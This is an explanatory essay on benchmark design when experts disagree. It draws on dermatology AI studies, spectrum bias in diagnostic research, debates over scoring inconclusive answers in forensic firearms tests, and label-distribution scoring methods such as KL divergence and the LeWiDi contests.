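A more recent dermatology study shows how easily a disputed answer key can make AI seem to have caught up with experts. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) used 78 cases that three dermatologists had each diagnosed. For each dermatologist in turn, it compared that person and three inexpensive AI models with the other two dermatologists. On the strictest measure, a top diagnosis had to match the other two dermatologists' joint first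 choice, which the best model did 29.1% of the time and the dermatologists 28.6%. On the loosest measure, which required only some overlap with either colleague's list, the dermatologists led by 74% to 68%.

Dolphin and Knowles describe the model as essentially on a par with a dermatologist on the strict measures. But a dermatologist scores only about 30% on those measures, and differences in skill should be hard to see there if Elangovan and colleagues are right. The evidence is limited in both directions. With 78 cases, the six-point gap on the loose measure could be due to chance, and the researchers' selection method favoured cases on which dermatologists were less decisive.

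Cino and colleagues gave dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, 190 images that neural networks had repeatedly misclassified and 80 that every network had classified correctly. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the dermatologists' agreement with the answer key was 0.61 for the images the networks had classified correctly and 0.08 for the misclassified ones. The dermatologists also agreed less with one another on the misclassified images.

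Some of the 190 images may have been mislabeled rather than ambiguous. The researchers chose them because the networks contradicted the key, so any wrong labels in the dataset were likely to end up in this group. The dermatologists also had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because the images were blurred or low in quality. Deleting those would give a fairer measure of diagnostic skill, but clinics receive blurred images too, and a test without them cannot show whether a system will ask for a better one.

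### What medicine learned about difficult patients

Medical researchers met a version of this problem before AI benchmarks existed. In 1978 the physicians Ransohoff and Feinstein asked why so many diagnostic tests did well in early studies and then disappointed doctors. One reason was that the studies had covered too narrow a range of patients, a problem now called spectrum bias.

This problem often arises when a study compares patients who are clearly ill with people who are clearly healthy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) cites a review of 184 studies, which found that such designs overestimated a test's performance threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from the same population. The paper also describes studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. One that took every eligible patient in turn found that the scan detected 70%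 of clots. Others that did not recruit this way reported 100%, perhaps because they left out complex cases or ambiguous results.

Deleting disputed items from an AI test can narrow the range of cases in the same way. About 151 of the 500 CheXpert images showed an enlarged heart according to the majority label. A test builder who kept only unanimous images would keep about six of those 151. The remaining test would mostly measure whether a system can recognise a heart of normal size.

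The effect is not always large. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pools studies of a laboratory test, some of which had recruited people not suspected of having the disease. Removing those studies barely changed the overall result. But only five studies were left, and the test could plausibly detect anywhere from 59% to 92% of infections, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.

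A recent study of skin cancer diagnosis deliberately used a broad range of cases. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, in The ASCO Post, reports that 652 physicians took part and that the test drew on 1,117 cases. The best AI model was correct on 72.2% of cases and the most experienced physicians on 74.2% (McNulty, 2026). Earlier studies under tightly controlled conditions had often found AI equal to dermatologists or better. The two-point difference is small, and other differences between the studies could explain it, but spectrum bias would predict a difference in this direction.

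### Unclear results in medical studies

In medicine, Pavlou and colleagues advise against excluding patients whose test results are neither positive nor negative. They recommend a table with three rows for the test result (positive, indeterminate and negative) and two columns for whether the patient has the disease. To avoid overstating accuracy, researchers can then count every indeterminate result as an error, either a missed case if the patient was ill or a false alarm if the patient was healthy. Researchers call this the "intention to diagnose" approach.

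Dropping unresolved cases can change a test's score substantially. In CT scans of the heart's arteries, for example, calcium deposits can make part of an artery unreadable. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, readers could not evaluate 78 of 285 arteries. The scan's accuracy was 87% without those arteries and 66% with them.

That difference is unusually large, but the same tendency appears across studies. In *The Diagnostic Performance of Coronary Artery Angiography with 64-MSCT and Post 64-MSCT*, a positive scan multiplied the odds of disease by about seven in studies that included unreadable results, and by about 11 in studies that did not report including them. *A systematic review of the clinical effectiveness* of these scans calls excluding such results the "least preferred methodology" because it can favour the test.

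Leaving out unresolved cases can be reasonable. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed 26 heart scan studies with a statistical model that treats unreadable scans as missing data. Its estimates were close to those from leaving the scans out. Counting every unreadable scan as an error is a worst-case assumption, so it is bound to make the test look worse. If a scan is unreadable because the patient moved, that is not evidence about whether the patient is ill, and leaving the scan out gives a fair picture of how well readable scans work. A study should also report how often scans are unreadable, so that doctors know how often they will be left without an answer.

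*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* similarly separates uninterpretable results from valid but unclear ones. A blurred scan is uninterpretable, and researchers can treat it much like a missing one. A clear scan whose measurement falls between healthy and diseased is a valid result and needs different handling in the analysis. For the same reason, an AI test builder could separate damaged files from clear images that still divide experts.

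These medical rules only partly apply to cases experts never resolved. In the heart scan studies, the test under evaluation was unclear, but a second procedure, in which doctors pass a tube into the arteries, nearly always showed whether they were narrowed, and it failed to give a usable result in only 0.1% of cases. The "intention to diagnose" rule depends on such a procedure because it can be applied only when doctors can establish whether the patient was ill. Unresolved cases have no equivalent, so the medical rules work well when an AI system declines to answer a settled case but don't provide a way to score an answer to an unresolved one. The duty to account for unresolved cases still applies. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a standard for research on root canals and related conditions, requires authors to describe how they handled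 uncertain results from either the test or the procedure they checked it against.

### Choosing a treatment by purpose

Deleting unresolved cases is the right choice for testing whether a system reliably does things that people know how to check. A developer looking for bugs needs every recorded failure to be real. Deletion also helps when comparing the skill of two models, since cases on which experts split evenly only shrink the measured gap and add luck. Contradictory questions like the one about cattle stalls should be deleted whatever the purpose.

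A score that leaves out unresolved cases becomes misleading when someone uses it to predict how a system will perform in practice. If a fifth of a clinic's cases resemble the 200 split items in the worked example, a score of 95% describes only the other four-fifths. A hospital deciding which cases a doctor must review also needs to know how the system handles the unresolved fifth, especially whether it flags those cases as uncertain. Forensic studies that leave inconclusive answers out of their error rates have a similar problem.

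Test builders can also delete too many cases if they do it too early. The sleep technologists discussed earlier settled most of their disputed windows on review. Deleting every window on which they first disagreed would have removed thousands that the panel could settle and made the test easier.

Forcing a label is defensible when the minority probably made a slip, or when a reliable procedure such as a biopsy later settles the case. It is hard to defend when experts split evenly, because it rewards guessing and penalises a system that correctly reports the disagreement. Keeping the full label distribution avoids picking one answer, but a test builder who needs a single accuracy figure would do better to drop the evenly split cases and report how many there were.

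## What did forensic science learn from scoring inconclusive answers?

Firearms examiners often have to testify that they cannot determine which gun fired a bullet. Forensic scientists have argued for years about how to score that answer in a test. They still disagree even though test designers know which gun fired each bullet, and the reasons are relevant to scoring an AI system that answers "unsettled".

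### How a black-box study works

A gun leaves fine marks on the bullet and cartridge case, the metal shell that holds the bullet and the powder. Examiners compare these marks under a microscope to judge whether the same gun fired two items. In a black-box study, researchers give examiners pairs whose origin the researchers know, and record the answers without examining the reasoning. "Identification" means that the same gun fired both items, "elimination" means that different guns did, and "inconclusive" means that the marks don't support either answer. A false positive is an identification of a pair from different guns, and a false negative is an elimination of a pair from the same gun.

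*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports 8,640 comparisons by 173 American examiners. The false-positive rate was about 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases, and the false-negative rates were 2.9% and 1.9%. Prosecutors have cited these low rates to persuade judges to admit firearms evidence.

The most common answer was "inconclusive", which examiners gave in 3,922 of the 8,502 scored comparisons, or 46%. When the items came from different guns, the share rose to 65% for bullets and 51% for cartridge cases. Examiners almost never matched a bullet to the wrong gun, but they correctly ruled out the wrong gun only 34% of the time.

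Monson and colleagues kept inconclusive answers in the total but did not count them as errors. They deliberately chose guns and steel ammunition that produce poor marks, and they argue that an examiner who lacks enough marks should say so rather than guess. They think inconclusive answers should not be added to false positives, which are dangerous mistakes, because an inconclusive answer implicates nobody.

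Albright and Scurich (2024), in *A call for open science in forensics*, reply that low error rates mean little if examiners can skip the comparisons they find hard. *How to make better forensic decisions* explains this with signal detection theory, a standard way to model decisions based on noisy evidence. In this model, an examiner rates how similar the marks in each pair look, then identifies pairs above an upper cut-off, eliminates pairs below a lower one, and calls the rest inconclusive. Moving the cut-offs further apart reduces errors, even if the examiner is no better at telling guns apart.

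### One test, three error rates

Laboratories buy proficiency tests to check their staff. Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), a major supplier, usually reports error rates of 1% or less on its firearms tests, and its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make tests easier. The results of a 2023 CTS bullet test, number 23-5262, were therefore surprising.

In the test that Scurich and Albright (2026) describe in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, examiners received bullets from a known gun and had to decide whether it had also fired any of four other bullets. It had fired none of them. Item 4 was easy to eliminate because it came from a different type of gun, and 275 of 279 examiners got it right. Items 2, 3 and 5 all came from one other gun and were much harder.

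| Item | Identification (false) | Elimination (true) | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 | 88 | 135 |
| 3 | 51 | 92 | 137 |
| 5 | 53 | 92 | 135 |
| Total | 161 | 272 | 407 |

There are three common ways to turn these 840 answers into an error rate. If inconclusive answers stay in the total but don't count as errors, the rate is 161 out of 840, or 19.2%. If the scorer leaves them out, it is 161 out of 433, or 37.2%. (Scurich and Albright's text gives "as high as 35%", but the counts in their table give 37.2%.) If inconclusive answers count as errors, the rate is 568 out of 840, or 67.6%.

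The same three rules give very different results for the 2,842 pairs of bullets from different guns in the study by Monson and colleagues:

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | CTS test 23-5262 | Monson and colleagues, bullets |
|---|---|---|
| In the total, but not errors | 19.2% | 0.7% |
| Left out | 37.2% | 2.0% |
| Errors | 67.6% | 66.2% |

False identifications, which can send an innocent person to prison, were 27 times as common among examiners in the CTS test as in the other group. But when every inconclusive answer counts as an error, the two groups have almost the same error rate. That rule stops examiners from lowering their error rate by answering "inconclusive", but it also hides the difference in false identifications, which matters most to a defendant.

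Easy items also affect the result. Adding item 4 to the CTS calculation would lower the figure from 19.2% to 14.5%, with no change in anyone's performance on the hard bullets.

Inconclusive answers can be left out of the errors without being counted as correct. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Reply to Kukucka* about their study of handwriting examiners, which counted inconclusive answers as neither. Reported this way, the CTS results would show that examiners wrongly identified 19.2% of the hard bullets and correctly eliminated 32.4%, and that almost half the answers were neither.

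### Why CTS accepted two answers

CTS itself scored both "elimination" and "inconclusive" as correct, because elimination matched the ground truth and inconclusive matched the consensus, meaning the answer that most examiners give. CTS decided which answers to accept using results from three laboratories that had tried the test before distribution. Inconclusive was also the most common answer among the participants.

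This answer key judges examiners both by which gun fired the bullet and by what a competent examiner can tell from the marks. An examiner who saw enough to rule out the gun got the same credit as one who did not, so the scores could not show which was better.

A committee set up by the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), the profession's main organisation, found that nobody had swapped the samples and that the false identifications were real mistakes. Some examiners had assumed that at least one bullet had to match. Others had treated a lack of disagreement between marks as agreement. One examiner had planned to answer "inconclusive" but believed that the laboratory no longer allowed it, and so chose the nearest definite answer, which was wrong.

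The committee also said that an inconclusive answer can be inappropriate, but it gave no criterion for deciding when. A criterion would be hard to write because the kits differed. One committee member bought two kits and judged that the bullets in one had enough marks for a definite answer and the bullets in the other did not, even though the same gun had fired the corresponding bullets in both. "Inconclusive" may have been the best answer for one kit and too cautious for another, but CTS used the same answer key for every kit.

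### Can an inconclusive answer be wrong?

In 2020 Dror and Scurich argued that an inconclusive answer can be an error. They pointed out that if it never counted as one, an examiner who answered "inconclusive" to every comparison would have an error rate of zero. They also argued that when some examiners make an identification and others call the same evidence inconclusive, at least some of them must be mistaken. They proposed judging each answer by what the evidence supports, as determined by a panel of independent experts or by the majority of the study's participants. "Inconclusive" would be an error if the panel or majority found the marks sufficient for an identification, and a definite answer would be an error if they found the marks insufficient.

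Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2021), in *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle*, object that the proposed rule replaces a fact with an opinion. Either the same gun fired both bullets or it did not, and "inconclusive" describes the examiner's response, not a third possible state of the bullets. They also repeat Weller and Morris's objection that, under the rule, an examiner who correctly identifies the gun could be marked wrong because most colleagues were unsure. Dror and Scurich accepted this consequence. They replied that the examiner's conclusion should be judged by whether it had a justified basis, and that whether it was factually correct is irrelevant.

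Consensus is an unreliable way to tell a lucky guess from unusual skill, though Dror and Scurich have a point, because a lucky guess is not good forensic work. Monson and colleagues cite a study in which 226 examiners compared palm prints. In 45 instances, an examiner identified two prints as coming from the same person when the consensus was that they came from different people. The consensus was wrong in 36 of those instances, so scoring by consensus would have penalised many examiners for being right. These are exceptional cases, picked out by a particular kind of disagreement, and they don't show that a consensus is usually wrong.

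Biedermann and Kotsoglou also reject the idea that each piece of evidence has exactly one proper conclusion. An examiner who reports an identification has to decide how much risk of error to accept, which the marks alone cannot determine. *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?* (Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues, 2019) uses decision theory to argue that "inconclusive" can be a sound choice.

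Two examiners who agree about the evidence should sometimes report different conclusions. Suppose both think there is a 90% chance that a gun fired a bullet. One considers a false identification 50 times as bad as an unhelpful "inconclusive". If an "inconclusive" counts as a loss of 1, that examiner's expected loss from making the identification is 10% of 50, or 5, so "inconclusive" is the better answer. The other examiner considers a false identification only five times as bad, so the expected loss is 0.5 and an identification is better.

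Arkes and Koehler took a simpler position in 2021. They treat "inconclusive" as a statement that the available evidence is insufficient, so it is neither correct nor incorrect and should not enter the error rate. This fits a bullet with few marks better than it fits item 4 of the CTS test, where three examiners answered "inconclusive" although nearly everyone else could see that the gun was of a different type. Their answers suggest a gap in training, even though they were not false statements about the gun.

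In *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020) examined how the choice of rule changes the results of earlier studies. Besides the three rules above, they considered counting "inconclusive" as an elimination, since neither answer links a suspect's gun to the crime. On the CTS test this would again give 19.2%. For pairs of bullets from the same gun in the study by Monson and colleagues, it would raise the false-negative rate from 2.9% to 23.4%, because every inconclusive answer would count as a missed identification.

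### Following a method and having a good method

In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024), Swofford, Lund and colleagues at NIST, the American standards agency, tried to settle the dispute by separating method conformance from method performance. Conformance is whether the examiner followed the procedure, including its rules about how much agreement an identification requires. Performance is how well the method's answers distinguish same-gun pairs from different-gun pairs.

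An inconclusive answer fails on conformance if the evidence met the procedure's criteria for an identification. Such an answer is inappropriate but not incorrect, because it makes no claim about the gun. An examiner who makes an identification without enough marks has also broken the procedure, even if the identification turns out to be true. Examiners can also reach a wrong answer while following every rule.

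Dror and Scurich mainly wanted to know whether examiners had good grounds for their answers, while their critics wanted to measure how often the answers matched the truth. Much of the disagreement arose because a single error rate cannot measure both.

Checking conformance requires a procedure with explicit criteria. Firearms examiners look for "sufficient agreement" between marks, but the field has no clear numerical threshold for it. Until it has one, a laboratory that wants to know whether an inconclusive answer was appropriate will have to ask other examiners, which brings back the problems of relying on consensus. Scurich and Albright suggest that 3D measurements of the marks could eventually provide a better standard.

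### Reporting every type of answer

For performance, Swofford and colleagues recommend publishing a full table of answers against the truth, like the one that Pavlou and colleagues recommend for medical tests. Chapnick and colleagues tested 76 examiners on 3D scans of marks in 2020, with these results:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 453 | 38 | 0 | 491 |
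| Different guns | 3 | 254 | 436 | 693 |

A reader can calculate any of the disputed error rates from this table but cannot reconstruct the table from a pair of error rates, because many different tables could produce the same pair.

The table also shows what an inconclusive answer is worth as evidence. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, measure this with a likelihood ratio. It is the share of same-gun pairs that received a given answer, divided by the share of different-gun pairs that received it. A ratio of 1 means that the answer favours neither possibility. For the inconclusive answers in the table above, the calculation is:

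(38 / 491) / (254 / 693) = 0.077 / 0.367 ≈ 0.21

An inconclusive answer was therefore almost five times as common when different guns had fired the items. A court would multiply this ratio by the odds it had assigned before hearing from the examiner. If those odds were even, an inconclusive answer would lower the chance of a match from 50% to about 17%. If other evidence had put the odds at nine to one in favour of a match, the chance would fall from 90% to about 66%.

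Guyll and colleagues found a similar result in a study of 228 examiners, who made 1,811 comparisons of cartridge cases with only six errors but 382 inconclusive answers. For pairs from different guns, examiners were correct 99.1% of the time when inconclusive answers were excluded and 63.5% when they were counted. The likelihood ratio for "inconclusive" was 0.18 overall, but 0.31 for a Beretta model and 0.018 for a HiPoint, which leaves more marks. The HiPoint figure is imprecise because examiners gave only three inconclusive answers to same-gun pairs, but an inconclusive answer favoured the suspect for both guns. Guyll and colleagues conclude that prosecutors should disclose inconclusive results to the defence.

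In fingerprint work, an inconclusive answer can instead suggest that the prints match. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) analysed a large fingerprint study and found that inconclusive answers were 2.2 times as common when both prints came from the same finger. This count included prints that examiners had rejected as unusable. Two methods with equally low error rates can thus produce inconclusive answers with opposite meanings, and the error rates alone would not reveal the difference.

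Examiners can also qualify an inconclusive answer. In the study by Monson and colleagues, they could say that the marks showed some agreement, showed neither agreement nor disagreement, or showed some disagreement. The published counts for bullets give a likelihood ratio for each:

| Type of inconclusive answer | Same-gun pairs | Different-gun pairs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some agreement | 9.0% | 9.4% | 0.96 |
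| Neither | 8.9% | 29.8% | 0.30 |
| Some disagreement | 2.6% | 26.2% | 0.10 |

An inconclusive answer of "some agreement" was no evidence either way for bullets, but for cartridge cases it doubled the odds that the same gun had fired both items. A juror could not guess either fact from the wording, which sounds like a near match. These figures are averages over examiners with very different habits, and the bullets were unusually difficult, so the figures would not apply directly to an ordinary case.

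### Does the uncertainty come from the examiner or the evidence?

An inconclusive answer may reflect poor evidence or a cautious examiner. Luby and Kadane illustrate the difference with two imaginary studies in which a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. In the first, two of the eight examiners call every item inconclusive and the others never do. In the second, every examiner calls the same one of four items inconclusive and gives definite answers to the rest. The uncertainty comes from the examiners in the first study and from the evidence in the second.

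To measure this in real studies, they calculate how much the rate of inconclusive answers varies from examiner to examiner and from item to item. The examiners' share is:

examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance)

Some examiners received harder sets of items than others, so Luby and Kadane also used a statistical model from educational testing to correct for the difference. They applied both methods to the fingerprint study and to the bullets from the study by Monson and colleagues. The bullet figures below are for examiners who at least sometimes eliminated a gun based on microscopic marks.

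| Comparisons | Examiners' share, from raw answers | Examiners' share, from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, same finger | 6.5% | 6.7% |
| Fingerprints, different fingers | 15.5% | 20% |
| Bullets, same gun | 53% | 37% |
| Bullets, different guns | 74% | 87% |

Examiners mostly agreed on which fingerprints were unclear, but whether they called a comparison of bullets from different guns inconclusive depended much more on the individual examiner. Luby and Kadane count the share of inconclusive answers they attribute to examiners as errors. This raises the error rate for bullets from different guns from 0.8% to about 51%, and the equivalent rate for fingerprints from 0.1% to about 4%.

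These "failure rates" are harder to interpret than the variances. A large examiner share shows that examiners apply different standards, but not which standard is right, so there is no strong reason to count exactly that share of the answers as failures. The share also depends on which items were tested. The fingerprint study included everything from clear prints to useless ones, while the bullets came from a few gun models and one brand of ammunition. A wider range of bullets would probably have lowered the examiners' share.

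Some laboratories do not allow examiners to eliminate a gun on microscopic marks alone, so their examiners have to answer "inconclusive" however different the marks look. For examiners who never made such an elimination, the estimated examiner share for bullets from different guns is 25% from the raw answers and 99.5% from the model. These estimates are too far apart for either to be much use. Hofmann and colleagues also found large differences in inconclusive rates between regions with different norms for training and reporting.

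An experiment by Law and Morris, which Scurich and Albright describe, gives more direct evidence that examiners differ. Law and Morris made almost exact plastic copies of cartridge cases so that every examiner could compare the same marks. The examiners' answers still varied significantly. This variation cannot be due to differences between test kits, which may explain some of the disagreement in the CTS test.

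### Second opinions and tests that examiners recognise

Laboratories often ask a second examiner to verify a conclusion. The check may be blind, meaning the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion, but often it is not. One participant who made a false identification in the CTS test reported that a colleague had verified it. The colleague knew the original answer and agreed without discussion.

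Scurich and Albright found only one study comparing blind and ordinary verification in firearms work. Mattijssen and colleagues examined real cases in a European laboratory in 2020 and found that the odds of disagreement were five times as high when the second examiner didn't know the first examiner's conclusion. If examiners disagreed in 2% of ordinary checks, for example, they would disagree in about 9% of blind ones. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second.

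The study used real cases whose correct answers were unknown, so it cannot show that blind checks catch more errors. But it does show that agreement between two examiners is weaker evidence when one has seen the other's answer. The same is true of adjudication, so a test builder should collect each expert's label before showing them the others' labels. Otherwise, experts could defer to one another, making some unresolved cases look settled.

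Examiners may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center slips mock cases into its examiners' normal work. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*, examiners sometimes recognised these cases, and a 2025 analysis found that they were then 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". In an earlier survey, examiners estimated that about 20% of the results in their ordinary work were inconclusive, far below the share in many studies.

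The Houston result suggests an effect but is far from establishing it. Only three of 11 examiners spotted the mock cases in each type of test, and the laboratory designed the tests for quality control, not to study this effect. Other researchers dispute the analysis, and the journal that published it has opened an investigation. If the effect is real, black-box studies may understate how often examiners make mistakes in ordinary casework, where they seem readier to give a definite answer.

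### What applies to tests of AI systems

AI test builders can also use constructed cases, which let them check a system's answers even where human experts disagree. They can then report a full table of how often the system answers "yes", "no" and "unsettled" when the truth is yes and when it is no. A system that always answered "unsettled" would have no errors in this table, but no correct answers either. The table would also show whether "unsettled" is neutral or, as with the bullets, more common when the truth is no.

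Asking for a best guess separately from the decision to abstain also helps. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, recommend recording inconclusive answers separately from forced choices. In their experiment, 44 fingerprint experts and 44 novices rated difficult pairs of prints on a 12-point scale from "sure different" to "sure same", with no option to abstain. The experts were right 83% of the time and the novices 59%. If the researchers had let people skip the hard pairs, a cautious novice might have looked as accurate as an expert.

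An AI system could be tested by having it say which answer is more likely, and then whether the evidence is good enough to report that answer. If it often abstains even though its guesses are accurate, it has a high threshold for reporting. If its guesses are no better than chance, it cannot do the task and is right to abstain. Developers would need a different remedy for each case. The instructions should also state what counts as enough evidence. Otherwise the test will partly measure how the system interprets a vague rule, as happened with the firearms examiners.

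The method can't score an answer about the King bullet, even though a fact exists, because nobody knows which row of the table the answer belongs in. A test builder can only estimate a system's performance on such a case from its results on similar constructed cases, and it is hard to make those similar enough. The head of the Houston laboratory told Undark that its quality team is still working out how to make test bullets look as if they had passed through a person and hit a wall. Bullets fired into a laboratory tank come out in much better condition.

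When a question has no single right answer, the table has no rows. For example, no constructed case could show which of the psychiatrists was right about how plainly an AI system should state its limits. A likelihood ratio would be meaningless for such a question, because it compares how often a system gives an answer when something is true with how often it gives that answer when it is false. Evaluators could still score answers by consensus, but a low score would show only that the system and the panel apply different standards.

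## Can a distribution of expert judgements replace the single correct answer?

When experts disagree about a case, a test builder can record how their judgements split instead of choosing one label. If six of ten radiologists see an enlarged heart and four do not, the answer key lists 60% and 40%, and a system scores well if it predicts that split. This label distribution preserves the disagreement, which would be lost if the builder deleted the case or forced a single label. It also changes what the test measures, because a system can predict the radiologists' split perfectly without knowing whether the heart is enlarged.

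### From one label to a set of shares

The usual method is label distribution learning, which Geng (2014) developed in *Label Distribution Learning* for items that several labels describe at once, such as a face whose expression mixes surprise and fear. Each possible label gets a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the expression it describes, and the numbers add up to 1. An ordinary label is the special case in which one number is 1 and the rest are 0. The model outputs a probability for every label, and training brings these probabilities as close as possible to the target numbers.

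*Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification* (2022) later applied the method to the votes of ten remote-sensing experts on satellite images. It used the votes as targets so that a network would learn to predict how the experts' votes were split.

The same mathematics can describe expert disagreement, but the numbers mean something different. Geng states that a label's number is not the probability that the label is correct. Every label with a number above zero is correct, because the face does show both emotions. But if ten experts split six to four over whether a gun fired a bullet, they can't all be right.

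### Measuring how far a prediction is from the experts

Test builders need a measure of how far a system's probabilities are from the experts' shares. Three common ones are below, where pᵢ is the share of experts who chose answer i and qᵢ is the probability the system gave it:

- Cross-entropy: −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)
- Total variation distance: ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

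Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on how divided the experts are. The system can't change that term, so training on either measure gives the same result, as *Deep Label Distribution Learning with Label Ambiguity* (2016) shows. KL divergence, measured in nats, is easier to read in a report because a perfect prediction scores 0. Total variation, which runs from 0 to 1, is the system's largest error in predicting the share of experts who chose any answer or group of answers.

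Suppose ten experts split six, three and one among three diagnoses, so p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If a system gives the diagnoses probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, its KL divergence is:

0.6 ln(0.6/0.98) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.01) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ 0.96 nats

| System's probabilities | Top answer matches majority? | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Yes | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
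| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | Yes | 1.85 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | Yes | Infinite | Infinite | 0.10 |

All three systems would get the same accuracy score. Both KL divergence and total variation separate the accurate forecast from the overconfident one, but they give different results for the system in the last row. Its total variation is small because its forecast is close to the experts' judgements, but its KL divergence is infinite because it gave zero probability to an answer that one expert chose. Test builders can avoid infinite scores by setting a small minimum probability.

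KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. Swapping p and q for the overconfident system lowers its divergence from 0.96 to 0.42, so a report should state the order.

### How many experts does each case need?

The experts on a panel are a sample of all the experts who might have been asked. If a share p of that larger group would choose an answer, the share choosing it on a panel of n experts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 0.6, the standard error is 0.22 with five experts, 0.10 with 25 and 0.05 with 100.

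A panel of five can therefore misrepresent a group split 60 to 40. About 32% of the time, most of the panel will hold the group's minority view. About 9% of the time, all five will agree and the case will look settled. Even a system that predicted the true split exactly would differ from the panel's share by 17 percentage points on average, compared with about eight for a panel of 25.

Small panels cause a further problem for total variation. Suppose nine in ten experts would say yes. A panel of five will then say yes unanimously 59% of the time. A system that always predicts 100% will be off by ten points on average, while a system that predicts the true 90% will be off by 12, so the system that ignores the minority scores better. Cross-entropy doesn't have this flaw, since predicting the true share gives the best average score even with one expert per case.

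Experts cost money, so more of them per case usually means fewer cases. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used simulations to study this trade-off. They fitted the simulations to real datasets in which many people had rated the same items, then compared two artificial systems. One gave answers in the same proportions as the human population, and the other did so with noise mixed in. The researchers varied the number of items and the number of ratings per item to find the smallest budget that reliably told the systems apart. These are the results for three of the datasets when the noise made up 30% of the mixture:

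| Dataset | Judged by match with the majority | Judged by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive content across cultures | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

Spending the budget on more items is better for matching the majority judgement, while more raters per item help in matching the whole distribution. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, that more than ten are often necessary, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

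The general point is sound, but the table shouldn't be followed literally. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 per item covers only about eight items. Eight were enough in the simulation because all items came from the same simple statistical model, but eight X-rays could hardly represent radiology. The same experiments measured how precisely each design estimated the gap between the systems. For total variation, the most precise designs on these three datasets used only five to seven raters per item.

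The simulation also drew as many answers from each AI system as it did from people, so some of the benefit of extra ratings may have come from measuring the systems better, which is cheap in practice. Pandita and colleagues could not afford the ratings needed to check their results on newly collected data. For a test of medical diagnosis whose score depends on the distribution, ten or more doctors per case is a reasonable aim, but only if the budget still covers the range of cases that doctors see.

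### Do systems predict disagreement well?

Two datasets made this kind of scoring practical. In 2019, Peterson and colleagues published CIFAR-10H, with about 50 human judgements for each of 10,000 small photographs. ChaosNLI followed a year later, with judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. It has 100 new judgements for each of 4,645 examples, chosen because no more than three of five earlier annotators had agreed on them. By 2021, Basile and colleagues were describing the inclusion of disagreement in evaluation as the logical next step, and the Learning with Disagreements series of contests had begun.

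*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third contest. Fifteen teams built systems to predict how people had judged sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and another was to predict each annotator's label.

The results were much better on some datasets than others. In the paraphrase dataset, annotators rated how close two questions were in meaning on a scale from −5 to 5. Four annotators compared "Have you seen an alien craft?" with "Have you ever seen an alien?" and answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The organisers scored predictions on this dataset with the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the ratings are, so predicting 4 when everyone said 5 is a smaller mistake than predicting −5. The best system was off by about one point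 on average, compared with 3.2 for a baseline that predicted the same distribution for every item.

On irony, the best system's estimate of the share of annotators who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for the same kind of baseline. It is hard to say how much better a system could have done, because each item had only about five annotators. With so few, even a perfect forecast would be off by 17 points on average for items that divide people 60 to 40.

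The organisers had dropped cross-entropy, their earlier measure, because research had found that it behaved counterintuitively. For irony they used the Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation. With so few annotators, this measure can favour systems that understate minority views. One of the two teams that tied for first place on irony had trained its system to minimise the Manhattan distance directly, so its success may be due partly to the measure as well as to better modelling of irony.

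The top three teams overall all predicted individual annotators' labels and then combined the predictions into a distribution. One of these teams removed parts of its system to see what mattered, and found that examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped a lot, while age, gender and similar details made almost no difference. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, also got competitive results this way, though they think training directly on label distributions deserves more attention.

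Learning individual habits works best when the same few people label everything, as the four paraphrase annotators did. But everyone who labelled test items in the contest had also labelled training items, so the results did not show whether a system can predict how new annotators would label. This matters a lot for a test of expert opinion, because a hospital wants to know how dermatologists in general would divide over a mole, and a system that has learned the habits of four particular dermatologists may not be able to predict that.

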